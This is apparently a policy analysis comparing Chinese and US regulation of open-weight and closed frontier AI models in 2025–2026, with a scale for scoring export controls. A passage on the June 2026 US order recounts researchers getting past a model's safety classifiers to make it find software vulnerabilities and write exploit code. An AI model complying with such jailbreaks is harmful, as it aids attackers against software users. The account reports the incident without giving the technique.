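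American developers created something like a natural test when they strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. For about two months, no Chinese company released a flagship model. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats K3.1 Pro's release in October as proof that Chinese progress does not rest on copying, and repeats Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from its own design. One model is thin evidence, particularly as Moonshot could have gathered training material before the defences went up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen to up to nine months and names the crackdown on distillation among the causes. If it widens that far while Chinese companies get more chips, the sceptics who think Chinese progress depends on distillation will look right.

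The best measure of who is ahead depends on what a government fears. The gap between the best models on sale matters most if it mainly fears losing its companies' income, and the cybersecurity gap matters most if it fears attacks. Anyone testing the claim has to pick the measure before looking at what the government did.

### A scale for policy

The instruments that governments use on open weights can be arranged in five steps.

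| Step | Policy | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active support | Pays for open models, buys them or promotes them abroad |
| 2 | Permission | Has no special rule against releasing a model |
| 3 | Registration or review | Makes developers report a release or submit the model, but cannot refuse |
| 4 | Licence | Requires approval for the most capable models, and can refuse |
| 5 | Prohibition | Forbids release of a whole class of models |

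Step 4 differs from step 3 in that an official can refuse permission. A voluntary review stays at step 2 because a developer may skip it. A government that funds small open models but requires a licence for the largest ones belongs at step 4, with a note about the funding, because the claim is about the best models. The numbers only rank the steps. Moving from 3 to 4 may be a far bigger change than moving from 1 to 2, so averages are meaningless.

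Each government needs three separate scores, one each for its restrictions on its own developers' open weights, on their closed models offered abroad, and on foreign open weights coming in. A government has tightened if any of these scores rises between two dates.

The Biden administration's licence rule of January 2025 is a convenient example, because it came and went within months.

| | Own open weights | Own closed models abroad | Foreign open weights |
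|---|---|---|---|
| In force before the rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| As written | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| In force after its withdrawal | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rule did not cover published weights, so the score in the first column does not change. The rule as written would raise the middle column to 4, because developers would have needed permission to send the weights of their best closed models abroad. But the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect, as Cheung and Wang point out, so the score for law in force stayed at 2. Someone who scored announcements would record a sharp tightening and then a sharp loosening, neither of which happened in law.

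The licence behind the 4 applied to files but not to access over the internet. The middle column reached 4 in practice only in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic restricted access. Both the rule and the order count as a 4 for closed models abroad, and neither changes the score for open weights.

### Common mistakes

The most common error is to treat a company's decision as state policy. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success. Its product director, Li Zixuan, gave commercial reasons: publishing brings fame and then customers, and Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service anyway. Treating the switch as Beijing's decision would make it look like evidence that trailing states support open weights. Alibaba would then also have to be explained as state policy, although Chinese media described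 an argument there in January 2026 between technical staff who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang report both cases, and neither involves a government instruction.

Drafts and proposals are easy to mistake for law, especially across a language barrier. China has a "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence", but scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote it on their own initiative, and its full title calls it an expert draft. At a court roundtable in May 2026, another scholar, Chen Bing, proposed a filing requirement for basic open models, export controls and security assessments for advanced ones, and almost no publication of the most sensitive models. These would be steps 3, 4 and 5 if the government adopted them, but so far they are one professor's suggestions. Cheung and Wang's title describes Beijing as "signalling"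 such a system, though they acknowledge that it has not reached legislation. Proposals are still worth recording, with their dates and in a separate column, because companies sometimes comply with a rule they expect before it is adopted.

Speeches and plans can also mislead. China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 promises to help countries of the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities, but Beijing could do that by offering cheap access to closed models, without releasing any more open weights. Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 praised both open source and control, so it can be read as support for either openness or restriction. Such statements become commitments when they come with a budget, a purchase or a rule that officials have to follow.

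The last mistake is to read a rule on services as a rule on weights. If a government blocks DeepSeek's app because the app sends personal data to China, its citizens can still download DeepSeek's weights and run them offline. The score for foreign open weights should rise only if the rule covers the weights themselves. The reverse is also a mistake, since a government can restrict downloads of the weights without restricting the online service.

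### What four countries can and cannot show

France and the United Arab Emirates have never had the world's best model. Their policies can show whether states that are behind support open weights, but not what such states do once they get ahead. The United States has led on the best public models throughout, and China has trailed. The claim is about what changes when a state goes from behind to ahead, and none of the four has done so on that measure. The lead has changed hands only in open weights, where the United States lost it to China around the start of 2025.

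Agreement between so few cases also proves little. If three in four governments favoured open weights regardless of their position, three trailing states would all favour them 42 percent of the time, and the full pattern of three open trailing states and one restrictive leader would occur about one time in ten. The real odds of a coincidence are probably higher, because these governments watch and copy one another. Four cases can still refute a universal law, since one clear exception is enough. They can also show how a government reached its decision, if officials recorded their reasons.

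Timing is the best evidence available. The claim gains support if a government that favoured release while it was behind moves to step 3 or higher for its own open weights soon after its developers catch up. It would gain more if the same government relaxed the rule after falling behind again. It would lose support if a government tightened while far behind and not catching up, or if one held a long lead and left its developers free to publish their best models. A change that comes straight after an election, an accident or another country's export controls supports one of the rival explanations at least as well.

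Even when a policy change has a clear date, it can be hard to tell whether the country was ahead or behind when it acted. China's commerce ministry proposed its export controls on 16 October 2026. By 佘's account, the best open-weight model was then 12 points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's main index, and K3.1 Pro was about to cut the gap to three. Chinese companies were therefore well behind on the day of the proposal but drawing level by 4 November. The ministry was already discussing limits with developers by early July, before Kimi K3 came out, so officials may have been responding to the gap as it stood in the spring. A fair test would use the average gap over the months when officials were drafting the rule, and would fix in advance how long a government may take to react.

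## China: from promoting open models to proposing export licences

China's government has encouraged open source since at least 2017. In October 2026, when the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones, the government proposed export licences for large models and immediately began requiring registration. Chinese companies have continued to publish their models' weights.

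### Support that predates language models

Chinese officials promote "open source and openness" (开源开放), a slogan from the government's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's drafters meant sharing technical advances across industries. They cannot have had today's language models in mind because, as Webster points out, the Google paper behind those models had come out only a few days before the plan. According to The Strategist, state media applied the slogan to cloud computing and data sets before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the state news agency Xinhua used it for AI chip design in March 2026.

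In 2021 the Chinese government used its 14th Five-Year Plan, the national economic programme, to encourage institutions to publish their code, because it thought this would speed up science and technology. Huawei had already spent the 2010s building operating systems with other people's open-source code.

China was behind the United States in software when officials wrote both plans, which fits the claim. But their support is older than the competition over language models, so it cannot have begun as a way to undercut American AI companies. The support was also very general, and nobody in 2017 was promising that a company could publish the country's most capable model.

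### Why the state supports open weights

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Webster thinks its success showed that China was not as far behind as foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+" plan, which included a promise to strengthen AI in the Global South. By then the state had several reasons to favour open models.

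Cheung and Wang stress the shortage of chips more than any other reason. American export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the best chips, but publishing their models lets programmers abroad improve them on their own machines. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described this in June 2025 as an arrangement in which "the government sets the stage, the market operates" and researchers do the hardest work.

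Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers models to run on their own chips. Nvidia's chips are hard to replace partly because developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, their accompanying software. In the unconfirmed transcript of his talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder said that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" this advantage, although factories could not yet make enough of them. Cheung and Wang note that Washington can stop shipments of chips but cannot stop Chinese chipmakers from tuning their products to open models.

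Influence abroad is another reason for China to promote open models. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created more than a decade ago. The bank goes through a long process before it funds anything, whereas developing countries can already download China's open models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

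Letting the state's own agencies run models offline is a weaker reason for China to favour open weights, since Beijing could obtain a Chinese company's weights even if the company didn't publish them. Chinese legal scholars say that a company could cut an agency off from a closed model even if the model is domestic. But Beijing could order the company to keep the service running.

Much of this account comes from scholars, engineers and company founders. It explains why open weights suit the Chinese state, but is weaker evidence of why officials chose to support them.

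### What the companies chose

Chinese companies have made different choices about openness under the same government. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, opened its flagship model after R1 to win attention and customers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, publishes some models but keeps its Doubao models and its best image and video generators closed. 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that Baidu, which began publishing weights in June 2025, has kept its newer ERNIE 5.0 closed.

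Alibaba has changed course more than once. It published most of its Qwen models but held back some of the best ones. Cheung and Wang say it withheld Qwen 3 Max, Webster says the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, and The Strategist says Qwen 3.7. These accounts could all be right if Alibaba withheld its strongest model in several generations while publishing smaller ones. The argument inside the company over paid access may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of its cloud business.

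On 19 July 2026 Alibaba said it would publish Qwen 3.8, and Webster reports that it then released the weights of the "Max" version. The Strategist says Alibaba was probably responding to Xi Jinping, who had called for openness two days earlier. It may have been, but it also had a commercial reason to respond, because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before Xi spoke. Alibaba also followed Moonshot in asking for a share of revenue from other companies that run its model for customers. If they pay, publishing a top model costs Alibaba less than it used to.

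The government has tolerated all of these choices. In a July statement, the chair of an international AI meeting in Shanghai called an open-source ecosystem "an important path to the inclusive development of AI" and asked governments to respect companies' own decisions on matters such as intellectual property. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had written in the party newspaper *People's Daily* in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs".

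Some Chinese companies closed their best models while the country was still behind and the state was praising open source, as one would expect if finances determine whether companies release weights. ByteDance has a huge business that does not depend on the goodwill of foreign programmers, and Alibaba can sell access through its own cloud. Their closed models are not evidence that Beijing has tightened its policy.

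### Proposals and meetings before the speech

Scholars were proposing restrictions before officials announced any. At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented his three tiers: filing for basic technology, security assessment and export controls for frontier technology, and near-closure for a "core" that bears on national security. Another speaker, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University, explained why a government might want such a system. Once people have altered a model and passed it on, neither its developer nor the regulator can see where it has gone. But Gu did not simply call for closure, and also described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for China's sovereignty.

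By early July, officials were discussing restrictions with companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and concerned foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. These accounts all rely on Reuters reporting, so they count as a single source.

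Moonshot nevertheless launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company publish such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Webster argues that the Chinese government could have stopped the release, by legal or other means, so it did not consider the model's risks unacceptable. An assessment by the American and British governments found K3 well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, although its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

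### Two readings of Xi's speech

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch. He set out "four views" on how AI should develop internationally. In the first, he called for openness and shared benefits and said that countries must encourage open source. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control.

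Some newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, understood the speech as an endorsement of open-source models. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the Communist Party gains too much from open source to give it up.

Webster and The Strategist read the speech more cautiously. Xi used the 2017 slogan, which can refer to research, tools, data or chips as well as models. The Strategist considers it vague enough that the government could withdraw open models without contradicting Xi. Webster finds the speech's pairing of openness with control familiar. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis. On this view, the government had not yet decided how to balance development and security.

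Later evidence fits the cautious reading better. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the state broadcaster's commentary account 玉渊谭天, says that officials began preparing new export rules in the first half of the year, so they were already working on them when Xi praised open source. In late July the same account had explained tiered controls to a general audience, which suggests that Chen's thinking had some official sympathy.

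### Announcement No. 48

China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued the rules on 16 October in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. The ministries proposed additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts, and told companies to register transfers of those technologies from that day, before the catalogue had changed.

The proposed additions cover 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The government would prohibit 14 of them outright and require licences for the other 26. A large AI model needs a licence if it meets any one of these tests, as 荣 reports them:

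- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another name for its weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

玉渊谭天 says the ministries chose numerical tests so companies would not have to guess what regulators wanted. Developers can easily apply the first two tests. The ranking test is harder to apply because a model can enter or leave the top ten without itself changing, and leaderboards rank models differently.

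Other AI items depend on a model's training data or purpose. The government would prohibit the export of any model trained on "core data", the category most sensitive for national security, however small the model. A model trained on "important data", one level down, would need a licence. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, might need a licence if it can break a job into 20 or more steps, or if at least 60 copies can work together, provided that it also reaches set levels of accuracy or speed. If the agent exists mainly to serve the armed forces, critical infrastructure or core government work and performs well enough, the government would forbid its export.

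What a company must do with a restricted model then depends on how it transfers the model. The table combines the announcement with a Q&A that the commerce ministry's press office published the same day.

| What the company does | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
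| Installs the model abroad on its own cloud | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |
| Transfers technology that is already public | No control |

The published draft is more lenient than the limits on foreign access itself that officials reportedly discussed in July. Companies may have persuaded them to drop those limits. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had kept adjusting some of the AI items as the industry developed, and that the draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions.

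Under the draft, a company would also face a harder application to sell a restricted model's weights to one foreign bank than to publish them for the whole world. If officials refused the sale, the company could publish the weights and the bank could download them. This suggests that the government's main aim is not to keep frontier models out of foreign hands.

Chen's tiers look stricter than the ministries' scheme. He wanted frontier open-source technology to go through a security assessment, while the ministries offer it an automatic licence. The ministries do forbid some exports, as he suggested for his core tier, but mostly because of the data or purpose involved rather than how capable a general model has become.

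Malicious software might be an exception, because one of the prohibited items is AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. Many strong general models can write such code if their safeguards fail, and the ministry does not explain in its answers whether this would put a general model on the prohibited list. An automatic licence would not help the developer of a model on that list, because prohibited exports cannot be licensed.

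### Does publishing Kimi K3 need a licence?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test and is the kind of model the draft restricts. It may well miss the test based on training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for every active parameter and every token, a token being a fragment of a word in the training text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 160 trillion tokens:

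6 × 104 billion × 160 trillion ≈ 10^26

Developers have more often reported using tens of trillions. Models built like K3, which have very many parameters but use few of them at once, therefore meet the size test long before they meet the training test.

K3's weights have been online since July, however, and the announcement excludes technology already made public through open-source release. Anyone abroad can keep using K3, and Moonshot needs no licence for those files. 荣 reaches the same conclusion about the published versions of Qwen 3.8 Max, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit and closed, so Baidu cannot use the exemption for it.

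The next model, however, would need the automatic licence, because its weights are not public until the company publishes them. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that companies have already released and future ones.

The licence's effect depends largely on how automatic approval is. The ministry says that companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they declare. If officials must approve every complete application, the licence is little more than registration, but if "basically" lets them hold back unusual cases, they could block the export of the next Kimi. The Dacheng lawyers said they now wanted clearer guidance on how to comply.

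### Registration since October

The licences are still a proposal, but companies must already register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take ownership or control of it. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice, and the requirement also covers transfers that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

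Applicants use the form to state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The form suits a sale, but a company that puts weights on Hugging Face has no particular recipient and expects no payment from most of the people who download them.

Companies have still had to deal with it. 玉渊谭天 reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered without trouble and had then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. It did not name the models or specify what each company had done. The account was also trying to calm fears of a ban, so it had reason to pick cases that went smoothly. Still, if the report is right, at least one company registered and released a model openly within a week of the announcement.

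Moonshot's next release is a better test because outsiders can check the dates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the "3T-class", meaning about 3 trillion parameters, which is over the size limit. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, compared with 11 days for K3, which came out before registration existed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights went up on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them and use them independently. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release, but the new rule did not noticeably delay it.

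Moonshot did make one concession to safety by removing hacking data before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This came a week after the ministries had proposed to control AI that writes malicious code, but nothing public connects it to a request from officials, and Moonshot could easily have had its own reasons. The model was still not harmless. The British government's AI Security Institute later found it about as good at attacking simulated networks as a leading American model from June.

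Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. What the ministries have done with them is not yet clear, and registration remains compulsory until the revised catalogue takes effect. On the five-step scale, where 1 is active support and 5 is prohibition, China's policy looks like this:

| | Before 16 October | In force since | As drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a listed model's weights | 1 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
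| Installing a listed closed model abroad | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Selling online access from China | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The government still promotes open source, but the scale is based on the strictest rule for the best models, so the score for publication has risen from 1 to 3. Whether the draft would raise it to 4 depends on what "basically" means. Installing a closed model already scored 3, because Chinese law required companies to register ordinary technology contracts after signing them. The main change is that companies now have to register them before signing.

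### The case that China supports the claim

The timing roughly fits the claim. China promoted open source for years while it was behind, and introduced its first special rule on publishing large models less than three weeks before the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, which brought the country close to parity.

Commentators close to the government attribute the need for controls to China's technological progress. 玉渊谭天 writes that China used to be on the defensive against foreign technology blockades, and that managing its own technology became a new problem as it approached the frontier in more fields. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly say that the country once depended on imported technology but now exports it as well, so it needs an up-to-date control list to keep core technology from leaking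 out.

China has done this in other industries. In July 2025 it added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries to the same catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, says the additions show China's confidence that it leads the world in these technologies. The October draft would do the same for solar power. Kotasthane and colleagues had used solar panels as an example of a product that China dominates but doesn't restrict. The panels themselves remain free to export, but companies would need licences for some of the technology used to make them, and the controls would also cover certain key machines.

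Under the top-ten test, whether a model needs a licence depends partly on how it compares with other models. The same model would need a licence while it is among the world's best and might not need one later, unless its size or training still brought it under the rule. The ministry also promises to take outdated technologies off the list. A government concerned only with danger would have no reason to do that, since a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears.

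### The case that it does not

China was still behind when it proposed export licences. Officials started work on the draft in the first half of 2026, before K3 was released and when the gap was probably wider than in October. If the claim is that states restrict once they are ahead, it cannot explain why China began drafting while behind. The claim could be changed to say that officials were preparing for a lead they expected, but then it would fit nearly any date.

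The result is also hard to call a turn against openness, because companies have continued to publish models that exceed the limits, and the draft makes it easier to publish a model than to sell it privately. The announcement may have more to do with companies and inventions leaving the country than with open weights. 荣 traces it to Manus, an AI agent that Chinese developers launched in spring 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta said it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment banned the purchase, and in August Manus said it would remain independent.

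The duty to register a change of control to a foreign owner would have covered a deal like the one for Manus. The State Council had already tightened the rules on Chinese investment abroad from 1 July. Manus was worth controlling because foreigners wanted to buy it, regardless of China's overall rank in AI, and Beijing's objection did not depend on Manus publishing a model.

China may also have proposed the licences because it considers the technologies dangerous. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could help with cyberattacks. The commerce ministry's explanation puts security first and gives malicious software as its main example. The same draft restricts biomedical technologies, including work on disease-causing microbes, and the ministry cites public health as the reason. China is much less dominant in biomedicine than in solar manufacturing,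 so a desire to protect a lead does not explain the whole list.

### How well the claim fits

China's case modestly supports the idea that a government starts to control its technology as it nears the frontier. China moved from promoting open models to compulsory registration within months of near parity, and the same pattern in batteries and solar power makes a coincidence less likely. The stronger idea, that a state stops giving models away once it leads, is untested here because China does not have the best model and has not stopped anyone from publishing.

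The proposed licence matters more for forecasting Beijing's next move than the registrations so far. Webster is right that the government could already have blocked a release, but it would have had to intervene in a particular case and perhaps explain itself. Under the draft, every developer of a large new model would apply to the ministry before publishing, and a refusal could look like routine administration. If a Chinese model leads the world and still gets its licence automatically, that will be strong evidence against the claim. A refusal would be good evidence for it, unless officials had a more specific reason, such as the data used in training.

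## The United States: restricting closed frontier models while promoting open ones

The United States has the strongest closed models but has trailed China in open-weight ones since early 2025. Its government treats the two differently. In June 2026, the government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models for 18 days. In August, it asked the makers of leading closed models to submit them for testing before release, but the request did not cover open models.

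The United States restricts closed frontier models, where its companies lead, and promotes open models, where they trail. Both policies seem to support the claim that states drift toward restriction when ahead and favour open weights when behind, but their dates fit it less well.

### Policy when America led in both

American companies still led in open models in July 2024. On 23 July Meta published Llama 3.1, and the largest version performed almost as well as the best closed models of the time. A week later the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights.

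NTIA had asked how much risk published weights add beyond that from closed models and ordinary internet searches. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep gathering evidence, test models for dangerous abilities and be ready to act if the added risk grew.

In January 2025 the Biden administration did act on model weights, but only closed ones. Its "AI diffusion" rule mostly limited exports of advanced chips, but it would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Companies from 18 allied countries would have had easier terms. China's ministries later chose the same 10^26 threshold for their own draft.

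The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The department thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and noted that the best of them were weaker than the best closed ones. Officials were relaxed about open weights partly because America's best models were closed, which is close to the reasoning behind the claim that states ahead in AI drift toward restriction.

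The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the administration promised a replacement, possibly a stricter one. A year later, the administration still had no general rule on exporting weights.

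### Support for open models since 2025

By July 2025 DeepSeek had shown that China could lead in open models. On 23 July the White House published America's AI Action Plan. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes it as a largely hands-off plan for "global AI dominance". The plan said that open models had geostrategic value because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. It let developers decide whether to release their models openly and promised to support open models, including by giving start-ups and universities easier access to computing power.

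Funding followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation, which funds American university research, committed $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. This is enough to move the United States to step 1 (active support) on the five-step scale, though it is very small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars American technology companies spend on AI each year.

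Later signals were mixed. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) reported that the White House omitted open-weight AI from its August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* still described Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. It called for a "safe harbour", which usually means legal protection for developers who meet certain conditions.

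### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

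Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models worldwide.

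Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. The company said the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

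Anthropic later ran the Amazon researchers' tests on other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the bypass gave foreigners nothing they could not already get from a Chinese company. The government may still have reasoned that a second bypass would expose more of Mythos's hacking ability, which Anthropic itself says exceeds that of any other model.

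### A novel use of export law

The Commerce Department imposed the licence through an "is-informed" letter. Just Security notes that such letters are fairly common for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually apply to particular customers, but this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

The letter gave two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had supported a ban on all foreigners before.

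Treating access as an export also contradicted the department's 2009, 2011 and 2014 advice to companies on cloud software, which is still on its website. Congress was meanwhile considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

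Three days later, the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for their foreign staff and Anthropic's. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

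By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to show the government future frontier models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and no licence requirement remained.

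### Testing before release

Ten days before that order, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a measure. It told security agencies to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before wider release, and the government helps choose which trusted partners get it next. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues stress a clause stating that the executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

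That clause resulted from a dispute inside the administration. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser who still had influence with him, pushed for it along with a White House economic official. Sacks also got the testing period shortened and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version in May because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness.

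It is doubtful that the scheme remained fully voluntary after 12 June. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies now comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The delay to GPT-5.6 supports this reading, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and clearly would not have chosen it.

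The administration finished the testing framework in early August and showed it to companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers a model only if the model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not define the last two terms. During the 30 days of testing, the model would stay in a high-security environment with logs of everyone who used it. The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.

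Under this definition, an American open-weight model as good as the best closed one would also escape review. A government trying to keep its lead would most want to review that model, because publishing it would give it to every rival at once. But Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, note that open models do not yet match the top American ones, so the exemption has done the government very little harm so far.

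At the meeting where officials presented the framework, they told companies that they were considering extending it to open weights, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

The administration has since added to its oversight of frontier developers. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'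 led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

### Chinese open models in the American market

Parts of the administration have tried to limit Chinese open models since 2025. That summer the Commerce Department drafted rules against them, based on its powers to protect American supply chains, and circulated the drafts inside the government. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports three other proposals from the same year. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American business unless they get a licence. Another was a security warning to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The third would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability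 for breaches.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Kimi K3 revived the idea. The head of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The administration also considered barring American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After an outcry from technology companies, it turned to making American models more competitive.

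The question stayed open. In mid-July a senior official had already hinted at further action on open-source models, though Semafor interpreted his remarks partly as a wish to strengthen America's own open developers (*White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*, 2026). Senator Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that the United States led in the most advanced closed models but that Chinese progress had exposed "alarming gaps". He worried that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese models.

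A ban on cheaper foreign models would protect American developers, but the administration has so far preferred to let American customers use them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the government's first concern is not protecting the leading companies' income.

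### Why export law hardly reaches published weights

American export rules exempt software and information already available to the public, so a company that has put a model's weights on Hugging Face does not need a new licence each time someone in Beijing downloads them. The Harvard Law Review links this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

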